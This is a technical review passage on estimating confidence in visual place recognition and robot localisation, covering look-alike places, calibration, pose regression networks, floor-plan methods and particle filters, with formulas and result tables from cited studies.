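### Comparing the two images in detail

Geometric verification goes back to the images and finds small distinctive features, such as corners and edges, in the query and its best match. It pairs up the features that look alike, then repeatedly picks a few pairs at random, works out the change of viewpoint they imply, and counts how many other pairs fit it. The pairs that fit are called inliers, and a large number of them is treated as high confidence.

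This was the most accurate approach in Zaffar and colleagues' comparison, where the best feature type, DELF, had a mean AUC-PR of 0.93. But it took about 1.6 seconds per query, while looking up a distance took 0.05 milliseconds. With MegaLoc, the accuracy advantage shrinks on easy datasets, but Sferrazza and colleagues still found a clear advantage on queries with large obstructions. On those queries, the SuperGlue matcher had an AUC-PR of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for distance and 0.46 for random numbers.

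Repeated structures can produce many inliers between photos of different places. Sferrazza and colleagues show a query that had 7 inliers with a photo of the right place and 26 with a photo of a different one. For each dataset, they also examined the match with the most inliers among those counted as wrong. In some datasets, including the Baidu shopping mall, the two photos appeared to show the same place. They attribute some of these cases to aliasing, but suspect that many are correct matches with faulty location labels.

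Some features, such as standard windows, recur in the same arrangement all over a map. In the supplementary material to their 2024 paper, Zaffar and colleagues gave an inlier less weight if the same feature also matched photos taken more than 25 metres away. With SIFT features, this raised the AUC-PR on a varied set of street photos from 0.70 to 0.87. The method took 2.7 seconds per query because it compared the query with 20 photos instead of one.

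Waheed and colleagues give the comparison to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text. They prompt it to compare permanent structures, look for inconsistencies and assume that the places differ unless there is strong evidence that they match. The model then accepts or rejects the match. With the best of the four models they tried in March 2026, precision rose by 16% on average, and the system still accepted a match for 79% of queries. It also accepted 29% of the wrong matches. Because the answer is only yes or no, it can be the same for a correct match in a unique lobby and a lucky one among identical corridors.

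### The dispute over spatial spread

Spatial Uncertainty Estimation (SUE), which Zaffar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the locations of the retrieved photos. It takes the ten best photos and gives each a weight w that falls with its descriptor distance d from the query. It then measures how widely their locations p spread around the weighted mean location p̄:

$$s=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\lVert p_i-\bar p\rVert^2}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=e^{-\lambda d_i},\quad \lambda=350$$

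Zaffar and colleagues treat a large spread as a sign of perceptual aliasing, because it means several places far apart resemble the query. Miller and colleagues state the opposite in their 2025 preprint, that SUE "fails to detect visual ambiguity where geographically distinct locations appear similar". In the journal version, they drop that sentence and object instead that SUE depends on the quality and coverage of the map and needs location data, which a system may not have.

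The published results do not agree either. The table gives mean AUC-PR. In the Miller column, the value for random numbers is an estimate from recall@1.

| Score | Zaffar and colleagues | Miller and colleagues | Sferrazza and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random numbers | – | about 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Smallest distance | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Smallest ÷ second smallest | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| SUE | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
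| Best geometric verification | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

SUE's 0.71 in the Miller column is weak evidence that it misses aliasing. An uninformative score would get about 0.84 on the same matches. SUE could fall that far below 0.84 only by rating many correct matches as less certain than wrong ones, so the set-up may be partly responsible. Miller and colleagues ran SUE on a general pretrained network, not the one Zaffar and colleagues used. They report that this raised SUE's uncertainty when the top ten photos looked alike but came from scattered places, which is how an aliasing detector should behave.

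SUE does better in other tests. In the Baidu mall, which Sferrazza and colleagues chose partly for its look-alike structures, it had an AUC-PR of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for both distance and the ratio. *KappaPlace* also ranks SUE ahead of those two scores on all four datasets where it compares them, although it uses a different measure.

The spread reveals look-alikes when they are far apart. Suppose three photos match the query equally well. If they show three corridors in a row, 40 metres apart, the spread is 1,067 square metres. If they show one corridor from positions a metre apart, the spread is 0.67 square metres. SUE can therefore distinguish these two cases, which RS and SD cannot do.

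This measure of spread fails when the look-alikes are close together. The two LaMAR-DG views from different floors were 0.4 metres apart horizontally and 7.6 metres apart vertically. If both matched equally well, a system using a flat floor plan would compute a spread of 0.04 square metres. With height included, the spread would be 14.5 square metres, about the same as for two photos taken 7.6 metres apart in a single corridor.

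SUE can also fail when the map has many more photos of one place than of another. If corridor A has a thousand photos and its look-alike B has one, nearly all the retrieved photos will come from A and the spread will be small, as Zaffar and colleagues acknowledge. This amounts to assuming that the robot visits A a thousand times as often as B. They tried to correct for this by giving more weight to photos in sparsely photographed areas. On a suburban dataset that they had resampled so that queries came evenly from all areas, the correction raised SUE's AUC-PR from 0.92 to as much as 0.96. On the original dataset, where queries were concentrated in the same areas as the photos, it lowered the AUC-PR from 0.89 to between 0.82 and 0.85.

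The weights can also hide look-alikes. In the example with similarities of 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90, the descriptor distances are 0.400, 0.424 and 0.447. With λ at 350, the second photo gets 0.02% of the first photo's weight, and the spread for corridors 40 metres apart drops from 1,067 to 0.33 square metres. Zaffar and colleagues tuned λ for one network, though SUE also worked on another, CosPlace, without retuning. SUE may still rank matches well when the spread is misleadingly small.

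Spatial spread can reveal aliasing, so the sentence in the 2025 preprint is too sweeping. But this works only if the look-alike places are all on the map, reach the shortlist with similar weights and are far enough apart. Even then, the spread is a single number. If a robot could be in either of two corridors, the spread can show that its position is uncertain but not which two corridors to check.

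### Ranking matches and being calibrated

AUC-PR depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a system gets eight of ten matches right and gives each correct match a confidence of 0.99 and each wrong one 0.98. Its AUC-PR is 1, the maximum, but its average confidence is about 99% and its accuracy is 80%. A system with the same accuracy that gives all ten matches 0.80 is calibrated, but its scores don't help find the two errors. Good ranking is enough for discarding the least certain matches, but a robot needs calibrated probabilities to combine a match with other evidence using Bayes' rule.

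SUE's weights show how far apart the two can be. Zaffar and colleagues point out in the supplement that, if every stored photo is equally likely beforehand, the weights can be read as probabilities:

$$P(\text{photo } i \text{ is the true match}\mid \text{query})=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

When two photos fit equally well, this calculation correctly gives each 50%. For similarities of 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90, it gives the best photo 99.98%, which seems too high for a lead of 0.01. Zaffar and colleagues chose λ because it ranked matches well, but a value can do that without producing accurate probabilities.

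One way to get a probability from a score is to fit a curve from score to accuracy, using matches known to be right or wrong. Sferrazza and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve, to inlier counts from one dataset and used it to estimate the probability of error on two others. They plotted the distribution of these probabilities but did not report how well they agreed with actual accuracy. Such a curve may not hold in a new building. Matches with an RS of 0.80 might nearly always be correct on a map with many overlapping photos, but only a third of the time in a building with three identical corridors.

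*KappaPlace* reports that it cuts calibration error by up to 50% compared with existing methods. On one set of San Francisco queries, the error was 0.421 for plain distance, 0.207 for SUE and 0.093 for the version of KappaPlace that leaves the original network unchanged. On Pittsburgh photos, SUE had a lower error than KappaPlace, 0.161 against 0.191. On AmsterTime, which pairs historical and recent photos of Amsterdam, KappaPlace had a higher error than plain distance, 0.310 against 0.209.

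These figures do not measure calibration in the usual sense, because none of the scores is a probability. The evaluation sorts queries into M bins, from most to least certain, and assigns bin i a target recall of

$$C_i=\frac{M-i}{M-1}$$

With five bins, the targets are 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. The error is then calculated like the ordinary ECE, with these targets in place of confidence and recall in place of accuracy. A system that was right every time, with its queries divided evenly among the bins, would have an error of 0.5. A low error shows that recall falls steadily from the most certain bin to the least certain, but not that a robot can treat a score of 70% as a 70% chance of being right. *KappaPlace* itself calls for better measures of uncertainty in retrieval.

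The paper also measures error for individual matches, by sorting query-photo pairs into bins and comparing the share of correct pairs with the same targets. This is closer to what a robot needs when it must choose among several candidates. On MSLS, a set of street photos from many cities, KappaPlace cut the error from 0.380 to 0.074 when the test used only the best match for each query. When the test used the ten best matches, where rival places are more likely to appear, KappaPlace had an error of 0.292, compared with 0.189 for plain distance.

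### A look-alike that is missing from the map

Suppose a robot has mapped corridor A and is now in corridor B, an identical but unmapped corridor on another floor. Its view matches a photo of A with a similarity of 0.92, and the next best photos have similarities of 0.55, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. This is the earlier list with one strong match, so RS is 0.56 and SD is 0.57, both low. SUE gives nearly all its weight to the photo of A and finds almost no spread. Geometric verification finds plenty of inliers because the doors and the fire extinguisher line up. A learned score may well indicate high confidence too, because the view is sharp and of a familiar kind, so every score supports a match to the wrong corridor.

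A better score of the same kind would not help, because all such scores depend only on the query image and the map, which are the same whichever corridor the robot is in. A threshold strict enough to reject the wrong match in B will also reject the correct match in A. The same applies to a vision-language model that compares the two photos, however capable it is.

A mapped place can also be missing from the shortlist. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* reports a search of an indoor recording for consecutive frames where the map had a photo taken nearby but none of the nine retrieved photos came from the right place. The search found such an episode in a building where the window blinds had changed position between recordings. A score based on those nine photos cannot compare the wrong candidates with a correct one. A better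 descriptor could bring the right photo onto the shortlist, but it would not help if nobody had photographed corridor B.

Most of the AUC-PR figures above are little evidence of how methods handle unmapped look-alikes. Zaffar and colleagues note that their datasets have no true negatives, which in place recognition usually means queries with no correct match on the map. In the journal version of their paper, Miller and colleagues list a missing match among the weaknesses of similarity scores, but the error they describe is too much uncertainty about correct matches, not the overconfidence in a wrong match that occurs in corridor B.

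The formula that turns SUE's weights into probabilities has the same gap. The probabilities of the stored photos add up to 1, so the formula gives no probability to the robot being somewhere unmapped. Bayes' rule can include that possibility if it is given a prior for it. If the robot sees this view in corridor A four times out of five and in unmapped corridor B the fifth time, its confidence in A should be 80%. The 20% for B has to come from information other than the photos, such as a record of which floors the robot can reach and which it has mapped.

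## Confidence from networks that output a position directly

A pose regression network computes the camera's pose from a new image in a single pass. It is trained on many images of one building or street, each labelled with the camera's pose. Its weights then serve as the map, so it doesn't need to look up stored photos as a place recognition system does. *PoseNet* (Kendall, Grimes and Cipolla, 2015) introduced the approach. Its network took 5 milliseconds per image and was accurate to about 2 metres and 6 degrees outdoors, and 0.5 metres and 10 degrees indoors.

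A basic pose regression network outputs a position without a confidence score. When an image is unlike anything on the map, a retrieval system usually gives it a low similarity and a geometric matcher usually finds few inliers, but in pose regression "every input yields a prediction" (Zangeneh, Dekel and colleagues, *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression*, 2025).

### How two places become one wrong place

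Suppose a camera sees exactly the same fire door and beige wall at 0 m and at 20 m along a corridor, and the training set has equal numbers of images from each spot. The network must give the same answer, c, for both. Its mean squared error is

$$\tfrac12(0-c)^2+\tfrac12(20-c)^2=(c-10)^2+100$$

The mean squared error is smallest at c = 10, where the camera never was. An answer of 0 m would be exactly right half the time, but its mean squared error is 200, twice the error at 10 m. Longer training only brings the network closer to 10 m. In general, squared error is smallest at the mean of the positions that share an image. With nine training images from 0 m for every one from 20 m, the answer would be 2 m.

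Using plain distance instead of squared distance helps only in some cases. With two equally common places 20 m apart, every point on the line between them has the same average error of 10 m. If one place is more common, that place has the lowest average error. But if four equally common camera positions, evenly spaced around a circular table with a radius of 1 m, give the same view, the centre of the table has the lowest average error, at 1 m compared with 1.21 m for any of the true positions. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Visual Localization in Ambiguous Scenes* (2023), Zangeneh, Bruns and colleagues use plain distance and warn that averaging it over all of a network's predictions leads to a compromise between the true poses.

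A network can also output a standard deviation σ along with its position μ, which together describe a Gaussian, or bell curve. Training then minimises the average of

$$\log\sigma+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where x is the true position. The minimum is at the mean and standard deviation of the training positions, which are both 10 m in the corridor. The large σ is a useful warning, but the curve still has a single peak at 10 m, where it is 1.65 times as high as at either true place. The range that should contain the camera half the time runs from 3.3 m to 16.7 m, and the camera is never in it. Like the spatial spread of retrieved photos, σ is a single number and doesn't show which two spots to check.

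### Low uncertainty about a well-learned view

Two common methods score confidence by how much position estimates vary. An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Dropout runs one network many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time. Both methods treat a wide spread of estimates as high uncertainty.

Dropout and ensembles work best for views with little training data, where the networks' outputs can differ widely. Thousands of training images may show the fire door, and all of them train every network to output the same compromise position. Five networks might output 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 m. The standard deviation is about 0.15 m, though every output is nearly 10 m from the closest place the camera could be. More images of the door would reduce the spread further. Dropout and ensembles are meant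 to capture epistemic uncertainty, but the uncertainty about the door comes from the view itself.

In *6D Camera Relocalization in Ambiguous Scenes via Continuous Multimodal Inference*, Bui, Birdal and colleagues (2020) tested dropout on rendered images of two tables. Each image of the dining table matched two camera poses, and each image of the round table matched four. Dropout found 50% of the poses for the dining table and 24.8% for the round table, or about one pose per image. The network predicted one of the matching poses instead of their average, but the spread of its predictions did not reflect the others.

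Zangeneh and colleagues (2025) tested how well several uncertainty scores rank errors across 18 scenes, using a rank correlation that is 1 if higher uncertainty always goes with larger error and 0 if the two are unrelated. Dropout's correlation with position error averaged 0.12. Their own score averaged 0.45, the best of the four methods, but fell as low as 0.06 in one scene. It measures how well an image and its predicted pose fit the training data, so it mainly detects unfamiliar views. On a campus route that only partly overlapped with the training route, and in different light, the network's median error was 24 m. The score rose with the error but levelled off for the largest errors.

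We can learn little from these correlations about look-alike places. For methods that give many answers per image, Zangeneh and colleagues computed the error from the 10% of answers closest to the truth. If a tenth of the answers are at the correct end of the corridor and the rest are at the wrong end, the error is close to zero, and a low uncertainty counts as correct.

### Several candidates at once

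Bui and colleagues' network outputs 50 candidate poses for each image, each with its own uncertainty and weight. It models uncertainty in position with a Gaussian and uncertainty in orientation with a Bingham distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian for rotations. The weighted candidates form a mixture distribution, which can have many peaks.

A mixture can put one peak at 0 m and another at 20 m, but ordinary training often makes all the candidates converge on the same pose. Bui and colleagues avoid this with a winner-takes-all rule. For each training image, nearly all of the correction goes to the candidate closest to the true pose, and the others share the small remainder. Suppose two candidates start at 8 m and 12 m. Images from 0 m pull the first towards 0, and images from 20 m pull the second towards 20, until each is near a true position. A separate part of the training adjusts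 the mixture weights to predict which candidate will be closest. If half the images come from each end, the weights should approach 50% each.

This method found 96% of the possible poses for the rendered dining table and 99.1% for the rendered round one. Bui and colleagues also recorded five real scenes with a handheld device: a set of blue chairs, a meeting table, a seminar room and two versions of a staircase. The resulting Ambiguous Relocalisation dataset has 2,414 training images and 1,326 test images.

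The first score for the real scenes takes the candidate with the highest weight as the answer, and the second takes the candidate closest to the true pose. A candidate counted as correct if it was within 0.3 m and 20 degrees of the true pose. The top-weighted candidate was correct for 68% of images on average, compared with 60% for a PoseNet with a newer backbone and 54% for dropout. The closest candidate was correct for 82%. At the meeting table, the two scores were 39% and 78%, so the top-weighted candidate was wrong in half of the images that had a correct candidate. The second score is lenient, since 50 guesses give a method many chances to be right, but it shows how much a system loses by returning only its first choice.

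The method is weakest at assigning weights to the candidate positions. When Zangeneh and colleagues tested a later version in 2023, it gave large probabilities to places that looked quite different from the query image. If a robot receives the right two corridors with weights of 95% and 5%, when the evidence supports 50% each, it will be too confident that it is in the first.

### Drawing samples instead of fixing the number of peaks

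The method in Zangeneh and colleagues' 2023 paper represents the distribution by sampled poses. One network converts the image into a Gaussian over a latent variable, a list of 16 numbers with no preset meaning. The system draws 1,000 samples from this Gaussian, and a second network converts each into a pose. If half the poses are at 0 m and half are at 20 m, the robot's belief has two peaks.

Training on all 1,000 samples would bring back the compromise at 10 m. For each training image, the method therefore uses only the fraction α of samples closest to the true pose y. With Z_α for that closest set, it minimises

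$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)+\frac{1}{|Z_\alpha|}\sum_{z\in Z_\alpha} d\bigl(f(z),y\bigr)$$

The first term uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, to measure how much q(z | x), the Gaussian for the image, differs from p(z), a standard Gaussian. Penalizing this difference keeps the latent values spread out, so that different ones can lead to different poses. The constant β weights this term. The second term is the average error of the chosen samples, where d combines the errors in position and rotation.

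The choice of α limits how many places the method can keep apart. With α = 0.2, an image from 0 m trains the nearest 200 samples and an image from 20 m trains another 200. With α = 0.8, each would train 800 of the same 1,000 samples, so at least 600 would be trained towards both places and drift towards the middle. In tests on rendered tables, α worked best below one divided by the number of true poses, but a very small α spread the samples almost evenly over the whole training area. Choosing α therefore requires a rough idea of how repetitive the building is.

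Zangeneh, Bruns and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Variational Autoencoders for Probabilistic Pose Regression*, removed that requirement. During training, an encoder now converts the true pose, instead of the image, into a Gaussian over z. A decoder receives both z and the image and has to reconstruct the pose. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid y)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} d\bigl(f(z_j,x),y\bigr)$$

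where M is the number of samples, and all of them count. The fire door image alone does not tell the decoder whether the answer is 0 m or 20 m, so it can reconstruct the pose only if the encoder puts the two places in different regions of z. For a view with a legible room number, the decoder can read the place from the image and ignore z. After training, the system discards the encoder and draws z from the whole standard Gaussian. The samples for the fire door then split between the two places, and those for the room number all land in one.

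The split of samples between identical-looking places follows the training set, as it did for the earlier agent that always answered "A, 90%". A place recorded nine times as often as another should therefore get nine times as many samples, and an identical corridor that nobody recorded gets none.

### How ambiguous the test images really are

In 2023, Zangeneh and colleagues found that a large fraction of the images in the Ambiguous Relocalisation dataset contained details unique to one place, even though the scenes looked ambiguous to a person. For one image of identical blue chairs, their network put nearly all its samples at the correct chair, probably because of something in the background. When they penalised large weights in the network, which makes it harder to learn fine detail, the samples spread to two other chairs, so this ambiguity came from the network's features rather than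 the scene.

They therefore recorded a harder scene, a ceiling of machine-made panels. One test image fitted six positions. Their method put samples at all six, while MapNet, a network that gives a single answer, picked a wrong location. Even this ceiling has some distinctive objects, including a Wi-Fi router and a smoke detector.

The table shows the percentage of test images that each method got right to within 0.2 m and 15 degrees. For the methods that output a distribution, an image counts as right if at least 10% of the samples are within those limits of the true pose, or 5% for the ceiling. The mixture is the later version, with ten candidates. The single-answer network is the 2023 method with the sampling removed.

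| Scene | Single answer | Mixture | Sampling, 2023 | Sampling, 2023 method re-run | Sampling, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blue chairs | 89 | 83 | 99 | 100 | 96 |
| Meeting table | 24 | 27 | 35 | 43 | 45 |
| Staircase | 44 | 48 | 62 | 61 | 58 |
| Staircase, extended | 24 | 43 | 53 | 19 | 48 |
| Seminar room | 53 | 79 | 90 | 86 | 92 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 19 | 31 | 60 | 73 |

The single-answer network got 89% of the blue chair images right but only 2% of the ceiling images. The chair result would hardly be possible if the chairs were indistinguishable, so the ceiling is the better test of whether a method can represent ambiguity. The 2024 method has a clear lead there. It got 53% of the ceiling images right with error limits of 0.1 m and 10 degrees, and 81% with limits of 0.3 m and 20 degrees.

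The fourth column comes from the 2024 paper, in which Zangeneh and colleagues corrected an error in their earlier code. They report that the correction improved the results, and the figure for the ceiling nearly doubled. The figure for the extended staircase, however, fell from 53% to 19%. This may be because the re-run used α = 0.05 for every scene, whereas the original used 0.20 for every scene except the ceiling. For the five older scenes, the methods in the last two columns, unlike those in the first three, also trained on extra images rendered from a 3D model of each scene.

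This way of scoring does not test calibration. A single answer has to be correct, but a distribution passes if a tenth of its samples are near the truth, wherever the rest are. Even for an image with a legible room number, a method that put 10% of its samples in the right room and 90% in a wrong one would get a perfect score. Zangeneh and colleagues suspect that the measure favours the wider peaks of their 2023 method.

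Unique details also complicate the results for mixtures. Bui and colleagues labelled several possible poses for images of the blue chairs and the meeting table, then counted how many of them each method found within a given distance. At the blue chairs, with a limit of 0.4 m, their mixture found 80% of the labelled poses and dropout found 16%. If an image contained a detail that identified the correct pose, a network that used it to give only that pose would score lower for omitting the others.

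### Newer networks and floor plans

Pose regression has become much more accurate. *MultiLoc* (2026) gives the network several mapped photos and their poses along with the query. It reports accuracy comparable to feature matching and describes this as a first for pose regression. In *GRLoc* (2025), the network outputs geometric quantities from which a solver calculates the pose. But more precise geometry does not show which of two identical corridors the robot is in. If all the reference photos came from the wrong corridor, a network like MultiLoc would probably return a precise position there.

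Diffusion and flow-matching models are natural successors to the latent-variable methods, and in 2024 Zangeneh and colleagues named diffusion as a promising next step. These models start with random numbers and gradually turn them into an answer. Different starting numbers can lead to different answers, so in principle such a model can put some samples at 0 m and the rest at 20 m. *QuacamFM* (2026) uses flow matching to estimate camera poses from a handful of photos, on the grounds that so few views often leave the pose ambiguous.

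How a system uses its samples matters as much as how it generates them. *PosePlaner* (2026) uses flow matching to produce several estimates of how the camera moved between two photos, then blends them into one with learned weights. Blending is reasonable when the estimates differ slightly, but an equal blend of 0 m and 20 m is again 10 m, which matches neither estimate.

Much of the recent work on ambiguity uses floor plans instead of photos or a trained map. A network estimates the distance to the nearest wall in several directions, and the system compares these distances with the ones it would expect from each pose on the plan. In Wüest, Engelmann and colleagues (2025), in *UnLoc*, the network also outputs an uncertainty for each distance. The likelihood of the image at pose s is

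$$p(o\mid s)=\prod_{j}\frac{1}{2b_j}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\hat d_j-d_j(s)|}{b_j}\right)$$

Here d̂_j is the estimated distance in direction j, b_j is its uncertainty, and d_j(s) is the distance on the plan. If the network estimates 3 m to a wall with an uncertainty of 0.2 m, a pose where the plan shows 3.4 m is 14% as likely as one where it shows exactly 3 m. If the wall is glass and the uncertainty is 1 m, the figure rises to 67%. In both cases, matching poses in two identical rooms get equal likelihoods. Uncertainty about the distance to the wall therefore stays separate from uncertainty about which room the agent is in, which appears as two peaks on the plan.

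The formula multiplies the likelihoods for all the directions together as if their errors were independent. If one glass wall makes ten estimates 0.4 m too long while the network reports an uncertainty of 0.2 m for each, the factor of 14% is applied ten times. The true pose is then about two billionths as likely as a wrong pose that happens to fit, so the system can assign almost all the probability to the wrong room.

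The shape of a room may also carry too little information. *PALMS+* (2025), another floor-plan method, shows location maps with several peaks and reports poor results for simple box-like views. Its accuracy within 1 m was 52.6% in one building and 8.3% in another. Wüest and colleagues tested their system on short recordings from a large university building, giving it the true wall distances. It succeeded in only 56.5% of cases with 15 images, but in all cases with 100. Part of the shortfall is due to timing, because success required all of the last ten positions to be within 1 m.

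*FreeLoc* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a diffusion model to this approach, but uses it to refine candidate poses. For candidates within 0.5 m of the true position, it cut the average error from 0.25 m to 0.18 m. Across all candidates, many of them in the wrong room, the average error fell only from 3.14 m to 3.09 m. From a single image, the full system's estimate was within 1 m of the true position 44.6% of the time on one dataset and 30.5% on another.

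*DisCo* (Meng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on choosing between the candidates. It takes the 1,000 best poses from the wall distances and merges neighbours, which leaves about 53 candidates. A second network then compares the photo with a 5-metre square of the floor plan around each one. This network can use clues that wall distances miss, such as whether a room's layout suits the furniture in the photo. On a large set of synthetic houses, DisCo placed 75.0% of single images within 1 m, compared with 40.4% for UnLoc. Adding a network that recognises doors and windows raised DisCo's share to 81.5%. In real, unfurnished homes the figures were 53.8% and 60.0%.

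The score for each candidate is the logarithm of the wall-distance likelihood plus half of the second network's output, which lies between 0 and 1. This score is not a probability. Even if the second network outputs 1 for one candidate and 0 for another, it changes the odds between them by a factor of only e^0.5, or 1.65. Meng and colleagues chose the factor of one half because it gave good recall, and their comparisons measure recall, not calibration.

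In 97.2% of the synthetic images, at least one of the 53 candidates was within 1 m of the true pose. So for about 22% of images, the system had a correct candidate but returned a different one. A program that receives all the candidates and their scores, rather than only the final answer, can still recover the correct pose from the next few views.

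## Using movement and earlier views to separate look-alike places

A robot that keeps several candidate positions can test them by moving. If it drives 2 m forward, each candidate moves 2 m forward too, and the next image should fit some of the new positions better than others. A Bayes filter does this with probabilities, applying Bayes' rule to each image in turn and using the result as the prior for the next.

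### Predict, then correct

The filter starts with a belief about the robot's pose, which may be spread evenly over the whole map. Thrun (2005), in *Probabilistic robotics*, divides each update into two steps. The first predicts the new belief from the robot's movement:

$$\overline{\mathrm{bel}}(x_t)=\int p(x_t\mid u_t,x_{t-1})\,\mathrm{bel}(x_{t-1})\,dx_{t-1}$$

Here u is the movement, and the first factor in the integral is the probability that this movement took the robot from its previous pose to the new one. The value of u usually comes from odometry, which estimates distance and turning from wheel rotation. Wheels slip, so this step spreads out the belief as well as shifting it.

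The second step corrects the prediction using the new image z:

$$\mathrm{bel}(x_t)=\eta\,p(z_t\mid x_t)\,\overline{\mathrm{bel}}(x_t)$$

The filter multiplies the predicted probability of each pose by the likelihood of the image at that pose. The constant η scales these products so that they sum to 1.

The filter stores only its latest belief, not earlier images. This is sound if earlier images and movements do not help predict the next image once the robot's pose is known. Thrun calls this the Markov assumption. It fails when something other than the pose, such as a crowd or the day's lighting, affects many images in a row.

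### Two corridors and a fire door

Suppose a robot stands at the entrance to one of two corridors that look the same, except that corridor A has a fire door after 6 m and corridor B has an identical one after 14 m. The robot has no reason to favour either corridor, so it assigns each a probability of 50%. It drives forward, taking an image every 2 m to check for a fire door. Its detector reports a door in 90% of images taken beside one and in 5% of images taken elsewhere.

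At 2 m and 4 m, the detector is equally likely to report no door in either corridor, so the belief does not change. At 6 m, the prediction step has moved half of the belief to the door in A and the other half to bare wall in B. If the detector reports a door, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18 in favour of A. If it reports no door, the ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 in favour of B. The table shows the belief in the true corridor when the detector makes no mistakes.

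| Distance driven | Report in A | Belief in A | Report in B | Belief in B |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 0 m | – | 50% | – | 50% |
| 2 m and 4 m | No door | 50% | No door | 50% |
| 6 m | Door | 94.7% | No door | 90.5% |
| 8 m to 12 m | No door | 94.7% | No door | 90.5% |
| 14 m | No door | 99.4% | Door | 99.4% |

If the robot is in A and the detector misses the door at 6 m, the belief in B wrongly rises to 90.5%. When no door appears at 14 m either, the belief returns to 50:50. The robot can correct its mistake because it never ruled out A.

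Seeing the fire door helps the robot tell the corridors apart only because it knows how far it has driven. The doors' positions differ by 8 m, far more than the likely odometry error on such a short drive. If the doors were at 6 m and 6.3 m, a little wheel slip could hide the difference. If the robot were switched on at an unknown point along a corridor, seeing the door would narrow its position only to 6 m along A or 14 m along B. It would then need to see a second landmark, such as the entrance, and know the distance between the two.

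In real buildings, a robot can take longer to work out where it is. *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (Thrun, Fox and colleagues, 2000) shows a robot in a symmetrical office building. After it had moved about 2 m, its belief about its position had two main peaks because of the symmetry. After another 2 m, it entered a room that broke the symmetry. Thrun also shows a robot in a different office, 54 m long, where the belief still had four peaks after 28 m of travel and settled only after about 55 m.

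If both corridors had their fire door at 6 m and matched in every other way, the agent could never work out from its movements and images which corridor it was in. If a pose in A and the matching pose in B started with equal probability, the prediction and correction steps would keep them equal, even after a thousand images, because movements and images would have the same probabilities in both corridors. A belief that started at 70:30 would also stay there. Only information from outside the corridors, such as the floor where the lift stopped, could change it.

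### Monte Carlo localisation

Computing an exact belief over every pose in a building is usually too demanding, so Monte Carlo localisation approximates it with a set of guesses called particles, each a complete pose. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the key idea as placing more particles where the probability is higher.

After each movement, the program shifts every particle by the odometry reading plus a small random error. It then weights each particle by the likelihood of the new image at that pose. Finally, in a step called resampling, it draws a new set of particles at random from the old one, in proportion to their weights, so it may copy a high-weight particle several times and drop a low-weight one.

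With 1,000 particles, about 500 start in each corridor. When the detector reports a door at 6 m, particles in A get a weight of 0.90 and those in B a weight of 0.05. The new set has about 947 particles in A and 53 in B. If the report was a false alarm, those 53 allow the robot to recover.

A system that uses learned descriptors also has to convert the similarity between two images into a likelihood. Lowry's *The Semantics of Context* reports on a system that localised correctly in 10% of places with one conversion model and over 70% with another, with no other changes. The two models had learned from images taken at different times of day, and the worse one had learned from images taken at the same time of day as the test images. Lowry points out that matching needs to be strict to separate look-alike places but permissive to recognise places whose appearance has changed.

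### Using the belief to choose reference photos

*Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* uses the belief to choose which mapped photos to compare with the current image. It groups the map's photos into places and tracks the robot with 200 particles. After each movement, it adds up the particle weights in each place and keeps every place with at least 10% of the leading place's total. It selects up to nine photos from these places and passes them, with the current image, to a neural network that estimates the camera's pose. That pose and the image's descriptor determine the new weights.

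The study tested this on the episode in which none of the nine retrieved photos showed the right place and matching each image separately kept failing. With the filter, the estimate stayed close to the true position. Besides smoothing out wrong answers, the filter gave the network photos from the area where the robot had just been.

The researchers chose this one case because retrieval failed there, and they chose it before running their own method on it. They do not present it as a general measure of robustness. Both methods also processed the recording from its beginning, so the filter could form a good belief before the difficult stretch. The result shows that a correct belief can survive an ambiguous stretch, but a robot switched on in the middle of that stretch would have no such belief to rely on.

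The study's broader results cover one indoor and two driving datasets, and include errors of all kinds.

| Dataset | Mean error without filter | Mean error with filter | Median error without filter | Median error with filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COLD (indoor) | 0.22 m | 0.12 m | 0.09 m | 0.08 m |
| 4Seasons (driving) | 1.40 m | 0.27 m | 0.14 m | 0.17 m |
| RobotCar (driving) | 1.69 m | 0.49 m | 0.34 m | 0.41 m |

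On the driving datasets, the filter made the typical position estimate slightly less precise but greatly reduced the mean error, which a few very wrong estimates can dominate.

### How a filter becomes falsely certain

A particle filter can discard the correct position by chance. Thrun gives the extreme example of a robot that never moves and has no sensors, so it gets no information about its position. Each resampling still drops some particles and copies others. Eventually every particle is a copy of the same one, which makes the position estimate look exact.

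The same can happen in two identical corridors. A cloud split 500:500 may become 515:485 after one resampling and 530:470 after the next, and nothing in the process restores an even split. If every draw is independent and the images always fit both corridors equally well, a cloud of 1,000 particles takes about 1,400 resamplings on average to end up entirely in one corridor, and a cloud of 100 takes about 140. The robot's belief in that corridor has then risen from 50% to 100% without any evidence, and half the time it is the wrong corridor.

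Milstein, Sánchez and Williamson, in *Robust Global Localization Using Clustered Particle Filtering*, observed premature certainty of this kind in a laser-equipped robot. They recorded routes in a nearly symmetrical room, each meant to keep two positions possible until its last part. On one of these recordings, ordinary Monte Carlo localisation found the right position in 50% of runs, the same as chance. On a recording from a long corridor with evenly spaced doors, it failed every time.

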